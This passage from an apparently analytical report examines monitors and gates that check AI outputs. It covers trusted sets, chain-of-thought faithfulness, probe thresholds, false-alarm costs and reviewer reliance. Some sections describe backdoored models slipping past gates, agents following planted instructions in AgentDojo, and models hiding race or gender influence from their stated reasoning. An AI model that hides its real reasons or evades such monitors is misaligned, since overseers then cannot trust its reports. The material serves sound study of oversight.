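Keenan and colleagues measured this effect on one image model by adding triggered images to the trusted set. When these made up 5% of the set, the AUROC of one version of their method fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Adding images with a different trigger made almost no difference. In a more extreme case from Min and colleagues, two of 56 backdoored models also misbehaved on clean inputs, and about 77% of attacks on those two got past the gate.

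A trusted set therefore has to contain outputs that the model reached properly, which is harder to establish than correctness. A radiologist can confirm that a patient has pneumonia, but not that the model based its diagnosis on the lungs. The hospital could check this with a counterfactual test, but it would need to know which feature to change, and the method was meant to work without that knowledge.

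The problem is worse for the lender. If its model lowers the score of every applicant from postcode A, and the trusted set includes many of those applicants, the penalty counts as normal and the gate will release the denials it causes. The method works better for faults that are rare or absent in the trusted set, such as a backdoor or a mark on scans from a hospital that has only just started sending them.

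## The model's own stated reasons

A language model can also state its reasons, either in an explanation after the answer or in step-by-step reasoning before it, known as a chain of thought. A gate can check this text, usually with a second language model, and reject the output if the text cites a disallowed feature. For example, if a lender's model writes that it denied a loan partly because of the postcode, the gate sends the denial to a loan officer. This works even when a vendor runs the model. The text may also name a feature that nobody had thought to put on the list of disallowed features.

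The model's stated reasons can be wrong in two ways. In an omission, the postcode changed the answer but is missing from them, so the gate releases a bad denial. In an invention, the postcode is listed as a reason although the answer would have been the same without it, so the gate rejects an acceptable denial.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a clear case of a model's explanations omitting a factor that influenced its choices. GPT-3.5, an older model, had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, one aged 54 and the other 26. When the older candidate was a man and the younger a woman, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose the older candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations cited gender, so a gate based on those explanations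 would have released all of these choices.

### Omissions, inventions and length

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, measure both errors by inserting a word into a question and running the model again. They record whether the answer changes and whether the new explanation contains the word. The share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention corresponds to a gate's detection rate, and the share of words mentioned among those that didn't change the answer corresponds to its false-alarm rate.

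In one example, a text described an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building. The model answered with 99.8% confidence that the text didn't establish whether the man was outdoors. With "greyish" inserted before "building", it answered with 93.8% confidence that he was outdoors. The new explanation cited the sweeping but not the inserted word.

Longer explanations tend to have fewer omissions and more inventions. An earlier test counted only omissions, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question. A gate that searched explanations like that for the applicant's postcode would reject every application. Siegel and colleagues therefore ask models for both concise and comprehensive explanations and combine the results into an AUROC. Across 75 models, larger and more capable ones did better on every measure. This is encouraging, but the results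 may not hold for race, because developers may well have discouraged models from mentioning it, whereas they have no reason to discourage mentions of a word like "greyish".

### Predicting the model's next answer

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer a similar case. In their test, a model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a slightly different case, and predicts the first model's answer to that case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. If the predictor's accuracy is a without the explanation and b with it, the normalised gain is

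(b − a) / (1 − a),

which is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the gain was 9.55 / 27.5, or about 35%.

The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with five models as predictors. It used 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Except in the dilemmas, the second case in each pair was a real record that differed from the first in one or two features. Using real records avoids the impossible combinations of features that editing a record can produce.

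Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with gains from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for a small Gemma model. The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse.

A plausible explanation might help a predictor even if a different model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gains fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family, so explanations do contain some information specific to the model that wrote them. But the replacement explanations still produced gains of 28 to 33%, which means most of the benefit didn't depend on which model wrote the explanation.

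The study also classed an explanation as highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after seeing it. The share of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Its explanation relied mainly on her occupation and didn't mention her race or marital status. When the record instead described a Black, divorced woman with the same job, age, hours and education, the model predicted she earned less.

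Both features changed at once, so the example doesn't show which of them mattered, or whether both were needed. A gate with both on its list would still have released the first prediction. The explanation did discuss the pay gap between men and women as a reason for doubt, so a gate with sex on its list might have rejected the prediction, although nobody had tested whether sex affected it.

Misleading explanations on the income data were about equally common whether or not the two records differed in race, sex or age. They were more common when the records differed in education or occupation. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe complicated reasoning and don't appear to be hiding social bias. That may be right, but the comparison can't show how often explanations omit race when race affects the answer. If race seldom changed an answer, there would have been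 few such omissions.

The average gain has the same limitation, because an explanation that correctly names occupation helps a predictor in most cases even if it omits the one feature on the gate's list.

Which text the gate reads also matters. For the Qwen models, explanations were better for prediction than chains of thought, which were more than five times as long. A long chain of thought may still mention a disallowed feature that a short explanation omits, but it also has more room for irrelevant mentions.

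### Text or image

A hospital might want its model to base a finding on the X-ray and not on the referral letter. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested whether models can identify which input decided an answer. They compared the written accounts of ten vision-language models, which accept both text and images, with the results of rerunning each model on different inputs.

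In one test, models saw two inputs together and wrote down the answer they would have given from each alone. One task was to identify a film's genre from its plot summary and poster. For 14% of films, the models reported that neither input alone would have led them to the same answer. When the models were rerun on each input alone, this was true of 38%.

In the other test, a model saw one input and predicted the answer it would give after seeing both. The table shows medians across models and starting inputs.

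| Task | The two inputs | Answers the model expected to change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | Plot summary and poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Symmetry of a function | Formula and graph | 0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow through a network | Table of numbers and drawing | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions | Two sets of three camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |

Models could also warn that their input was insufficient. On films, 78% of the answers with such a warning changed when the second input arrived, but only 14% of the answers that changed had carried a warning. A gate that relied on these warnings would have few false alarms but would miss most of the answers that would change.

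Part of the gap comes from the set-up. The film task counted one added or dropped genre as a changed answer, though 63% of answers still changed under a looser standard. The instructions also told models that repeating the current answer was expected if the second input would add nothing. Removing that sentence for two models raised the expected changes on films from 10% to 32%, still less than half of the 69% that occurred.

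Asking for the account also changed the answers, which is a more awkward result for a gate. With both film inputs present, about 55% of answers differed from the ones the same open models gave when asked a plain question. The gap remained when Javadov and colleagues used the same prompt for every run. But a hospital that adds a request for reasons to a model it has already validated may get different findings, and would have to validate it again.

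The models were good at identifying where the evidence was. People had labeled which camera view contained the answer to each driving question. When a model's account implied that just one set of views was sufficient, it was the right set 97% of the time. Locating the evidence is a different skill from reporting which evidence the model used. A radiology model could correctly point to the lungs as the place to look for pneumonia even if it had relied on the hospital's mark.

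### Unstated race and gender in decisions about people

The results are worse for the features that employers and lenders most need to check. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés with names that signalled different races and genders. With a simple prompt, instructions against discrimination kept interview rates nearly equal. When the prompt added details such as the company's name and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

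In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out its reasoning and selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Karvonen and Marks examined the 63 résumés for which the decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and the reasoning didn't acknowledge either feature in any of them.

Some of the 63 changes may have been random, with nothing to mention. But a gap that large in one direction can't all be noise. If all 63 were genuine and independent, zero mentions would mean, with 95% confidence, that a gate reading the reasoning would catch fewer than about 5% of such decisions.

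Removing names wouldn't solve the problem. In a separate test with anonymised résumés, several open models favoured members of alumni groups from historically Black colleges. Reasoning that praised such a membership would pass a gate that checked only for mentions of race.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched more widely in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, testing seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They had a language model propose features that might matter and write two versions of each application that differed in one of them. They counted a feature as an unstated influence if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. They found 52 such influences, which shifted decisions by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every gender effect favoured women, and every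 race effect favoured the minority group.

In the loan task, a 55-year-old janitor named Andre Thompson reported an income of $156,564 and a credit score of 567. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the income was "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model wrote that the same income was strong and approved the loan. Across 1,490 applications, specifying a minority ethnicity raised the approval rate by 6 points. The model cited ethnicity in its reasoning for only 1.7% of the changed decisions.

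That 1.7% isn't a typical rate, because the search kept only influences that the models rarely cited in their reasoning and discarded many that they cited often. In the loan task, for instance, a test of religious affiliation found an unstated effect in Claude Sonnet 4 but not in the other six models, which cited religion too often for it to count as unstated. So a gate that checks stated reasons would catch some demographic influence, but an employer couldn't tell from the text how much it missed.

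The gate can also misread the text. Arcuschin and colleagues used a model to detect cited features. On 100 samples that two of the researchers labelled, it was right 84% of the time, and the best alternatives were right 90%. A common mistake was to treat a passing mention as a reason.

That mistake would particularly affect Grok 4.1 Fast, whose reasoning often noted an applicant's likely ethnicity and then called it irrelevant. Grok's reasoning mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. A gate that searched for mentions would reject about two thirds of Grok's outputs and release nearly all of GPT-4.1's, regardless of how much race had affected either model's decisions.

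### Why omissions do more harm

Suppose race was decisive in 100 of 1,000 loan denials. The explanations cite race in 5 of those 100, and also in 45 of the other 900. The gate rejects 50 denials, but race was decisive in only 5 of them.

The 45 inventions are fairly easy to deal with, because a counterfactual test on the 50 rejected cases would clear them. The 95 omissions are harder, because nothing in the text distinguishes them from the 855 acceptable denials that the gate also released. To find them, the lender would have to run the same test on all 950 released cases, which would make the explanations unnecessary. An internal probe might identify some of the omissions, but only if it detected race in cases where the text didn't mention it.

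Inventions matter more when the model can't be reliably rerun, as with a long treatment plan whose wording changes every time. They can also be more common than omissions. Luo and colleagues counted 25 inventions and 12 omissions for one model on questions designed to elicit stereotypes. But a person can review a plan that the gate rejects, while nothing prompts anyone to look at one it has released.

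Luo and colleagues propose handling omissions without a list of disallowed features. A second model deletes everything from the input that the explanation didn't cite, and the original model answers again. In the nursing example, this would remove the candidates' genders before the second choice. They first tested the method on questions with a planted hint about the answer. For each part of a question, they measured how much it affected the answer and how often the explanations cited it. The correlation between these measures rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another.

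On the stereotype questions, the improvements were smaller and uncertain. One model's omissions fell from 12 to 6, but there was no drop for a smaller model that cited different features each time it answered. The method also leaves gender in place whenever the explanation cites it, so an employer would still need a gate for those cases. And it can delete legitimate evidence, because if an explanation didn't cite an applicant's missed payments, the model would ignore them in its second decision.

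### What rejection rewards

A vendor whose model triggers too many rejections could make it rely less on race, but it would be much easier to make it mention race less. The vendor could add an instruction not to discuss demographics, or switch from a model that writes like Grok to one that writes like GPT-4.1. The rejection rate would fall even if no applicant got a different decision.

A well-meant instruction can also have this effect. Luo and colleagues told models to ignore the planted hints and decide on the evidence alone. Among the answers that still followed a hint, the score for citing it fell from 0.23 to 0.02 for one model and from 0.12 to zero for the other. The instruction may well have reduced the hints' overall influence, but a gate based on the explanations would have missed nearly all of the remaining influence. The résumé prompts also contained instructions against discrimination,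 which may be one reason race never appeared in the reasoning.

A gate doesn't change the model by itself. But if a developer used the gate's rejections to train the model, training would favour any output that passes, including one that relies on race without mentioning it. Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models can learn to obscure their reasoning.

A lender can reduce both incentives by using a cited feature only to trigger a rerun, and by judging vendors on how often the decision changes in reruns of randomly chosen applications. If a model then mentioned race without relying on it, the lender would only have to do a few extra runs, and the vendor would gain nothing by removing the mention.

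## How many false alarms a gate raises and what they cost

Suppose a lender's model makes 10,000 decisions, and 100 of them rely on postcode. A gate with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% rejects 90 of those 100. It also wrongly rejects 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 rejections are justified, so the gate's precision is 15%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the gate would wrongly reject about 50 decisions, and its precision would be 65%. Premise 3 therefore depends on both how common the fault is and how good the signal is.

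### Precision and rare faults

Let π be the base rate, meaning the share of all outputs that rely on the disallowed feature. Let D be the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. Then

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

The table shows the result for a gate that detects 90% of bad outputs.

| Outputs that rely on the feature | Precision at 5% false alarms | Precision at 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
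| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 15% |

When a fault becomes ten times rarer, the false-alarm rate must fall about tenfold to keep the same precision. A gate that does well on a test set where half the outputs are bad may therefore be wrong about most of the outputs it rejects in daily use.

A lender can measure its gate's precision by running a counterfactual test on the rejected decisions. The detection rate is harder to measure. In the first example, the gate releases 9,415 decisions, only 10 of them bad. A random sample of 1,000 released decisions would contain about one bad decision on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. So a lender will usually know how many false alarms its gate raises long before it knows how many bad decisions the gate misses.

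### The break-even condition

Low precision is acceptable if a justified rejection prevents enough harm. Let h be the average harm that the gate avoids by rejecting a bad output, after subtracting the cost of handling the rejection, and let c be the cost of rejecting an acceptable one. The gate does more good than harm if

πDh > (1 − π)Fc,

which is the same as requiring

precision > c / (c + h).

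At a 5% false-alarm rate, the lender's gate raises 5.5 false alarms for each bad decision it stops. If an unnecessary review costs $30, the gate breaks even when each bad decision it stops would have done $165 of harm. At a 0.5% rate, the break-even harm falls to about $17. A wrongful loan denial probably does more than $165 of harm, so the gate could be worthwhile even at the 5% rate, where its precision is 15%. But the harm avoided depends on the fallback. If loan officers corrected only half of the bad decisions sent to them, the break-even harm would about double.

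A lender can also use the break-even condition to choose a threshold, as long as it applies the condition to the extra rejections and not to the total. In the report's first example, with 1,000 denials, lowering the attribution threshold from 0.10 to 0.05 caught 30 more bad denials and raised 135 more false alarms. Those extra rejections have a precision of 18%, although overall precision at the lower threshold is 33%. A lender whose break-even precision is 25% should keep the higher threshold, because the extra rejections would do more harm than good.

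### Why a high AUROC is not enough

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Suppose 8% of acceptable outputs score higher than any bad output, and every bad output scores higher than the remaining 92%. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that allows 5% false alarms lies above the score of every bad output, so the gate detects none of them.

Gao found a similar mismatch in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, where some tool results contain planted instructions. An agent that follows one is acting on text that should not have influenced it, which is fairly close to what a gate has to detect. The monitor read the agent's activations just after the agent received the planted text and predicted whether the agent would carry out the instruction. Each task had up to ten attempts.

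The monitor's AUROC was 0.92 for single attempts. At the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which at least one attempt followed the instruction, and at the 10% threshold it caught 4. It raised no false alarms at either setting, so both thresholds were too high for the test tasks. Part of the reason may be that AUROC compared single attempts, while the threshold had to be high enough to avoid false alarms across a whole set of attempts.

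Other monitors in the same experiment raised too many false alarms. Their thresholds were meant to give a false alarm rate of 10% but gave 18.7% and 20.0%, or 14 and 15 of the 75 tasks that had safe attempts. If the test tasks had come from the same distribution as the tasks used to set the thresholds, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two sets of tasks probably differed, as an operator's old and new cases often do.

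The test was small and covered one attack on one model with 7 billion parameters. Detecting none of 38 cases is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 8%. In two other settings, monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 detected 64% and 72% of the target cases at the 5% setting. These monitors could be useful, but an operator could not have predicted their detection rates from their AUROCs, and the monitor with the higher AUROC had the lower detection rate.

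A designer can train a monitor to do well at the false-alarm rates that matter instead of across the whole range. When Gao tried this in one case, AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% setting lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

### How many safe cases a threshold needs

An operator who wants to limit false alarms to 5% needs enough acceptable cases to set the threshold. The strictest threshold these cases can supply is the highest score among them. Let s be the score that exactly 5% of all acceptable cases exceed. The operator's threshold is too low only if every one of the m cases used to set it scores below s. For independent cases, the probability of that is 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the threshold is high enough, the operator needs

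0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4,

which means at least 59 cases. The same calculation gives 29 cases for a limit of 10% and 598 for a limit of 0.5%.

With exactly 59 safe cases, the operator has to set the threshold at the highest score, which may be too high to detect much. More cases allow a lower threshold. In Gao's experiments, 100 safe cases were enough to use the second-highest score for the 5% setting, and 372 were enough to use the twelfth-highest.

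Repeated runs of the same task don't count as independent cases. In a test with a web-browsing agent, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, but Gao had only 23 independent safe tasks for setting the threshold. That was too few to certify even a 10% limit, so the monitor had no usable threshold and raised no alarms. Its false-alarm rate of zero could be mistaken for success if viewed alone.

Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, the calculation assumes that future cases resemble the earlier ones. The AgentDojo thresholds met the requirement with 100 safe tasks, but two of the monitors still raised about twice as many false alarms as intended. The certificate covers only false alarms, so a useless monitor can pass.

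A lender handles enough applications to find 598 independent ones easily, but confirming that each decision is acceptable is harder. If the loan data is in a table, the lender can check quickly with a counterfactual test. For the same test, a hospital would have to edit 598 X-rays and confirm that each edit removed only the mark.

### Several checks on one task

An agent may take many actions in one task, and a gate that checks each of them has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a false-alarm rate of 5% and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is

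1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If twenty independent checks each have a 5% false alarm rate, the chance that a task triggers at least one false alarm is 64%. Gao shows that if the checks are not independent, the chance for ten checks can range from 5%, when the same tasks trigger every check, to 50%, when no task triggers more than one.

Ten independent checks would each need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% to keep the rate for the whole task at 5%. The operator could instead set the threshold using the highest score from each safe task. This would again require at least 59 independent tasks, but the operator wouldn't have to assume that checks within a task are independent.

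### Probes for tool-call errors

Research on tool use shows the false-alarm rates of current probes when they must catch most faults. A language model calling a tool can pick the wrong tool, leave out a required value or supply a wrong one. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect such errors from the activations at the end of each call. They collected 750 calls from each of 18 open models and left out models that made too many errors.

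Most of the probes had AUROCs above 0.80. With the threshold set to detect 90% of errors, the average false-alarm rate in the later layers was about 34% for models with 70 billion parameters and between 50 and 60% for models with about 8 billion.

The larger models made errors in roughly 11% of their calls. Out of 1,000 calls, a gate with these detection and false-alarm rates would stop about 99 of the 110 wrong calls and about 303 of the 890 correct ones, so about 25% of the calls it stopped would be wrong. If better models made errors in only 1% of calls, under 3% of the calls the same gate stopped would be wrong.

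An operator might tolerate this if a rejection only made the model try the call again, but not if a person had to approve 400 of every 1,000 calls. The operator could also leave badly formed calls and wrong data types to ordinary software, and use the probe mainly for errors that software can't recognise, such as a flight booked for the wrong date. Probes trained on some types of error also detected other types, often with AUROCs above 0.75, which helps when nobody can list every error in advance. These rates are for detecting errors, not reliance.

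### When the model changes

A threshold that works at first may stop working after a model update. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to flag harmful prompts and set the thresholds to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with its next public version without changing the probes or thresholds. They made 18 comparisons across 16 updates.

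The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons, fell by at least half in one, and changed by smaller factors in seven. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when the version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions replaced a base version. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911.

This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while a false-alarm rate depends on their level. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every score, the order stays the same and so does the AUROC, but the old threshold now flags 9% of harmless prompts. Real updates also changed the spread of the scores. The changes in mean and spread alone explained most of the changes in false alarms that Shire and Kim measured.

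In the one comparison where false alarms fell by at least half, the probe's detection rate dropped from 74% to 37%. This drop in detection is the more dangerous failure, because an operator who sees fewer alarms might think the new model is safer.

The updates that turned a base model into a chat model caused most of the problems. Further training of models that already followed instructions often changed little. However, the tests of these two kinds of update also used different input formats, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the type of update.

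The proposed repair is to run a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold so that it again flags 1% of them. With 1,000 prompts, this brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tested it. It also removed the extra detections that had come with the extra alarms. On the Mistral update, detection had risen from 40% to 79% with the old threshold, and resetting it lowered detection to 35%.

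The operator can use the same prompts to decide whether a reset is needed. A check based on the mean and spread of their scores caught 92% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and it correctly cleared 90% of the others. A check for a drop in AUROC caught only 2%.

A gate that checks what a decision relied on can't reuse its stored cases so easily after a model update. A harmless prompt is still harmless, but a decision that ignored postcode under the old model may depend on it under the new one. The lender would have to repeat the counterfactual tests on its stored applications before resetting the threshold.

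### When the server changes

An unchanged model can give a probe different activations for the same input. Servers process several inputs together in a batch, and the batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round at each step, a different order can give a slightly different total. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how often this changes a probe's verdict across three models, several batch sizes and three levels of numerical precision. The probes classified film reviews and detected spam.

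Switching between two configurations changed 0.08% of verdicts when the probes read only the prompt, and 2.8% when they read the twentieth token of the model's reply. Most of the changes in the second case happened because a rounding difference led the model to write a different word, and the two replies then diverged. Verdicts changed for 12.9% of inputs whose replies had diverged, but for only 0.15% of those whose replies appeared to match.

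Resetting the threshold wouldn't help here, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. Khatri recommends a decoding method that gives the same result for any batch size. The alternative is to run the finished text through the model again in a fixed configuration before applying the probe. That should give the same text the same verdict, although the text itself could still vary.

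For a lender whose model only reads applications, the relevant figure is the 0.08% for prompts, which is small enough to ignore for most purposes. The problem is bigger for a gate that reads the model's written reasoning, which could treat two identical applications differently because the server was busier when the second one arrived. This would be hard to detect from overall accuracy, which changed by only 0.31 percentage points on average at the twentieth token.

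### A monitor for brain-haemorrhage detection

A study of radiology software shows the trade-off between false alarms and corrected errors most clearly. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for a commercial tool that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Hospitals can't inspect how such a tool works internally, so the monitor uses five other models trained for the same task. Each model classifies the scan as showing bleeding or not, and the monitor counts how many agree with the tool.

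The number of models that agree with the tool determines whether a radiologist should have more, the same or less confidence in its result. If all five agree, the grade is "increased". When the tool reports a haemorrhage, the grade is "similar" if three or four models agree and "decreased" if two or fewer do. When the tool reports no haemorrhage, the grade is "decreased" only if all five models disagree.

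A false alarm here is a correct result graded "decreased". The next table compares false alarms with the relative gain in accuracy if radiologists corrected every error among the results with that grade. The three rows approximate the hospital's emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients.

| Scans with a haemorrhage | Accuracy gain when the tool reports one | False alarms | Accuracy gain when the tool reports none | False alarms |
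|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

When haemorrhages are rare, a larger share of the tool's positive reports are wrong, so the monitor has more errors to find among them. At 5% prevalence, 98% of the tool's negative reports are correct, and even most of those the monitor flags are correct. As prevalence falls, the monitor therefore becomes more useful for checking positive reports and less useful for checking negative ones.

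Fang and colleagues conclude that false alarms outweigh the benefit for negative reports at low prevalence. But they compare percentages, which gives a false alarm the same weight as an uncorrected error. At 5% prevalence, their figures imply about 14 false alarms and 4 corrected errors per 1,000 scans. By the break-even condition, the alarms are worthwhile if missing a haemorrhage is more than 3.5 times as bad as an unnecessary second look. It surely is, as long as radiologists still take the alarms seriously and don't have more urgent scans waiting.

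These results come from stored scans, not from radiologists using the monitor at work. All five models agreed with the tool on 138 of its 592 errors, mostly where the bleeding was very faint or something else closely resembled it. The same kind of failure could occur if the tool and the five models had all learned the same shortcut, such as relying on a hospital's mark. Their agreement would then increase the radiologist's confidence for a bad reason.

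In Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), some of the same researchers ask policymakers to consider requiring healthcare AI vendors to provide monitoring after deployment. The prevalence figures are a good reason for such a rule to let each clinic set its own thresholds, since a threshold that suits an emergency department may waste time in an outpatient clinic.

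### Review time, delay and uneven burden

The most visible effect of a false alarm is the loss of the reviewer's time. If each of the lender's 585 rejections takes a loan officer 20 minutes to review, the reviews take 195 hours, of which 165 go to acceptable decisions. That is a little over two hours of work for each bad decision found. Medicine can require more reviews per error. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* considers a rule that flags a haemorrhage tool's result if its confidence is below 60%. The rule would send 73 more scans, or 2.46%, to a radiologist and reduce missed haemorrhages by three. That is about 24 extra reviews for each additional haemorrhage caught, which still seems worthwhile for a condition that can kill.

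A counterfactual test on each rejected decision could reduce this burden by automatically clearing most false alarms, much as the second stage does in Anthropic's system.

Delay depends on how many cases the reviewers can handle. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 decisions a day and its gate rejects 58 or 59 of them, but its officers can review only 50. After 20 working days, about 170 applicants are waiting, and a new case waits more than three days. If a model update then raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%, the gate would reject about 158 decisions a day and the queue would grow by more than 100 daily. Applicants whose decisions were good would wait in the same queue. In a hospital, a false alarm on one scan can also delay the reading of another patient's urgent scan. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* treats the frequency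 of disruptive false alerts, along with accuracy, as a factor in such a tool's practical value.

A gate's false-alarm rate can be much higher for one group than its average suggests. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a monitor that used only visible information had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. These rates are imprecise because the monitor raised only two false alarms, both on Slack tasks. A postcode gate, however, is likely to concentrate its false alarms in this way. If 1,980 of the 9,900 acceptable decisions concern people from postcode A, and all 495 false alarms fall on them, the overall rate is 5% but the rate for people from postcode A is 25%.

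Whether a false alarm hurts an applicant depends on the decision. A second look at a denial gives the applicant another chance, but a second look at an approval only delays the money. A gate meant to protect people from one postcode could therefore slow down their loans. The lender can check for this by reporting false alarms separately for approvals and denials in each area.

False alarms can affect some users more than others, and model updates can make this worse. Shire and Kim ran their probes on 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a set designed to reveal excessive caution. At one layer of the updated Mistral model, the share of these prompts that the probes flagged rose from 5% to 48%. People who ask harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones would get many more false alarms than the average user.

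### Correct outputs lost

A false alarm can also turn a correct output into a wrong one if the fallback changes the output. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) measured this effect for a fallback in which the model reconsiders its own reasoning. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved maths problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. Another model located the first mistake in each solution. Theron then replaced the stated confidence at that step with either 10% or 95% and let the model continue.

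The low number led to more correct final answers, because it prompted some models to go back and fix the mistake. But when Theron inserted it after a sound step, models sometimes abandoned reasoning that had been right. Let g be the gain in correct answers after a mistake and l the loss after a sound step. Interrupting the model raises accuracy only if the monitor's precision is above

l / (g + l).

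This is the earlier break-even condition, measured in correct answers. Theron tested each model with its standard instructions and with an added instruction to recheck its work when its confidence was below 50%.

| Model | Instructions | Gain after a mistake | Loss after a sound step | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | 6.3 points | 3.5 points | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Re-examine | 15.0 points | 5.8 points | 27.7% |
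| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 10.2 points | 13.0 points | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Re-examine | 15.9 points | 22.8 points | 58.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Standard | 3.7 points | 7.6 points | 67.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Re-examine | 2.5 points | 11.0 points | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | Standard | 22.5 points | 18.1 points | 44.6% |
| Phi-4 | Re-examine | 35.0 points | 9.1 points | 20.5% |

A monitor with the lender's original precision of 15% would lower accuracy for all four models, whichever instructions they had. A monitor with 65% precision would help three of them but not Mistral. So a monitor can be useful with one model and harmful with another, even if its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

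The lowest figure, 20.5%, is also the least certain because it is based on only 18 sound solutions, and the loss could have been due to chance. All four models are small by current standards, and larger ones may recover from interruptions more easily or less easily.

The break-even figures also assume a single interruption at the right step. If the first mistake is in step six, a monitor that checks every step with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 23% chance of interrupting one of the five sound steps before it. Theron therefore recommends a stricter threshold for monitors that check every step, even though it would let more mistakes through.

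## What people do with flags and withheld outputs

In Theron's experiment, the model responded to the alarm by reconsidering its reasoning. Usually the alarm goes to a person, such as a loan officer or a radiologist, so premise 4 depends on what that person does. The gate is useless if the reviewer repeats the model's mistake, and harmful if they replace sound decisions with worse ones. The designer can influence this by choosing whether the reviewer sees the output with its explanation, the output with a warning, or no output.

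### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) names the four combinations of following or overriding a system that is right or wrong.

| | Person follows the output | Person overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
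| Output is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental overriding |
| Output is wrong | Detrimental adherence | Corrective overriding |

Suppose a task has two possible answers and the system is right with probability a. If a person follows a share H of the right outputs and overrides a share C of the wrong ones, the final accuracy is

aH + (1 − a)C.

Accuracy can therefore change without anyone getting better at spotting mistakes. If the system is right 75% of the time, a person who overrides 30% of its outputs at random will be right 60% of the time, and a person who overrides 10% at random will be right 70% of the time. A better measure is how much more often people override wrong outputs than right ones, which is zero for both.

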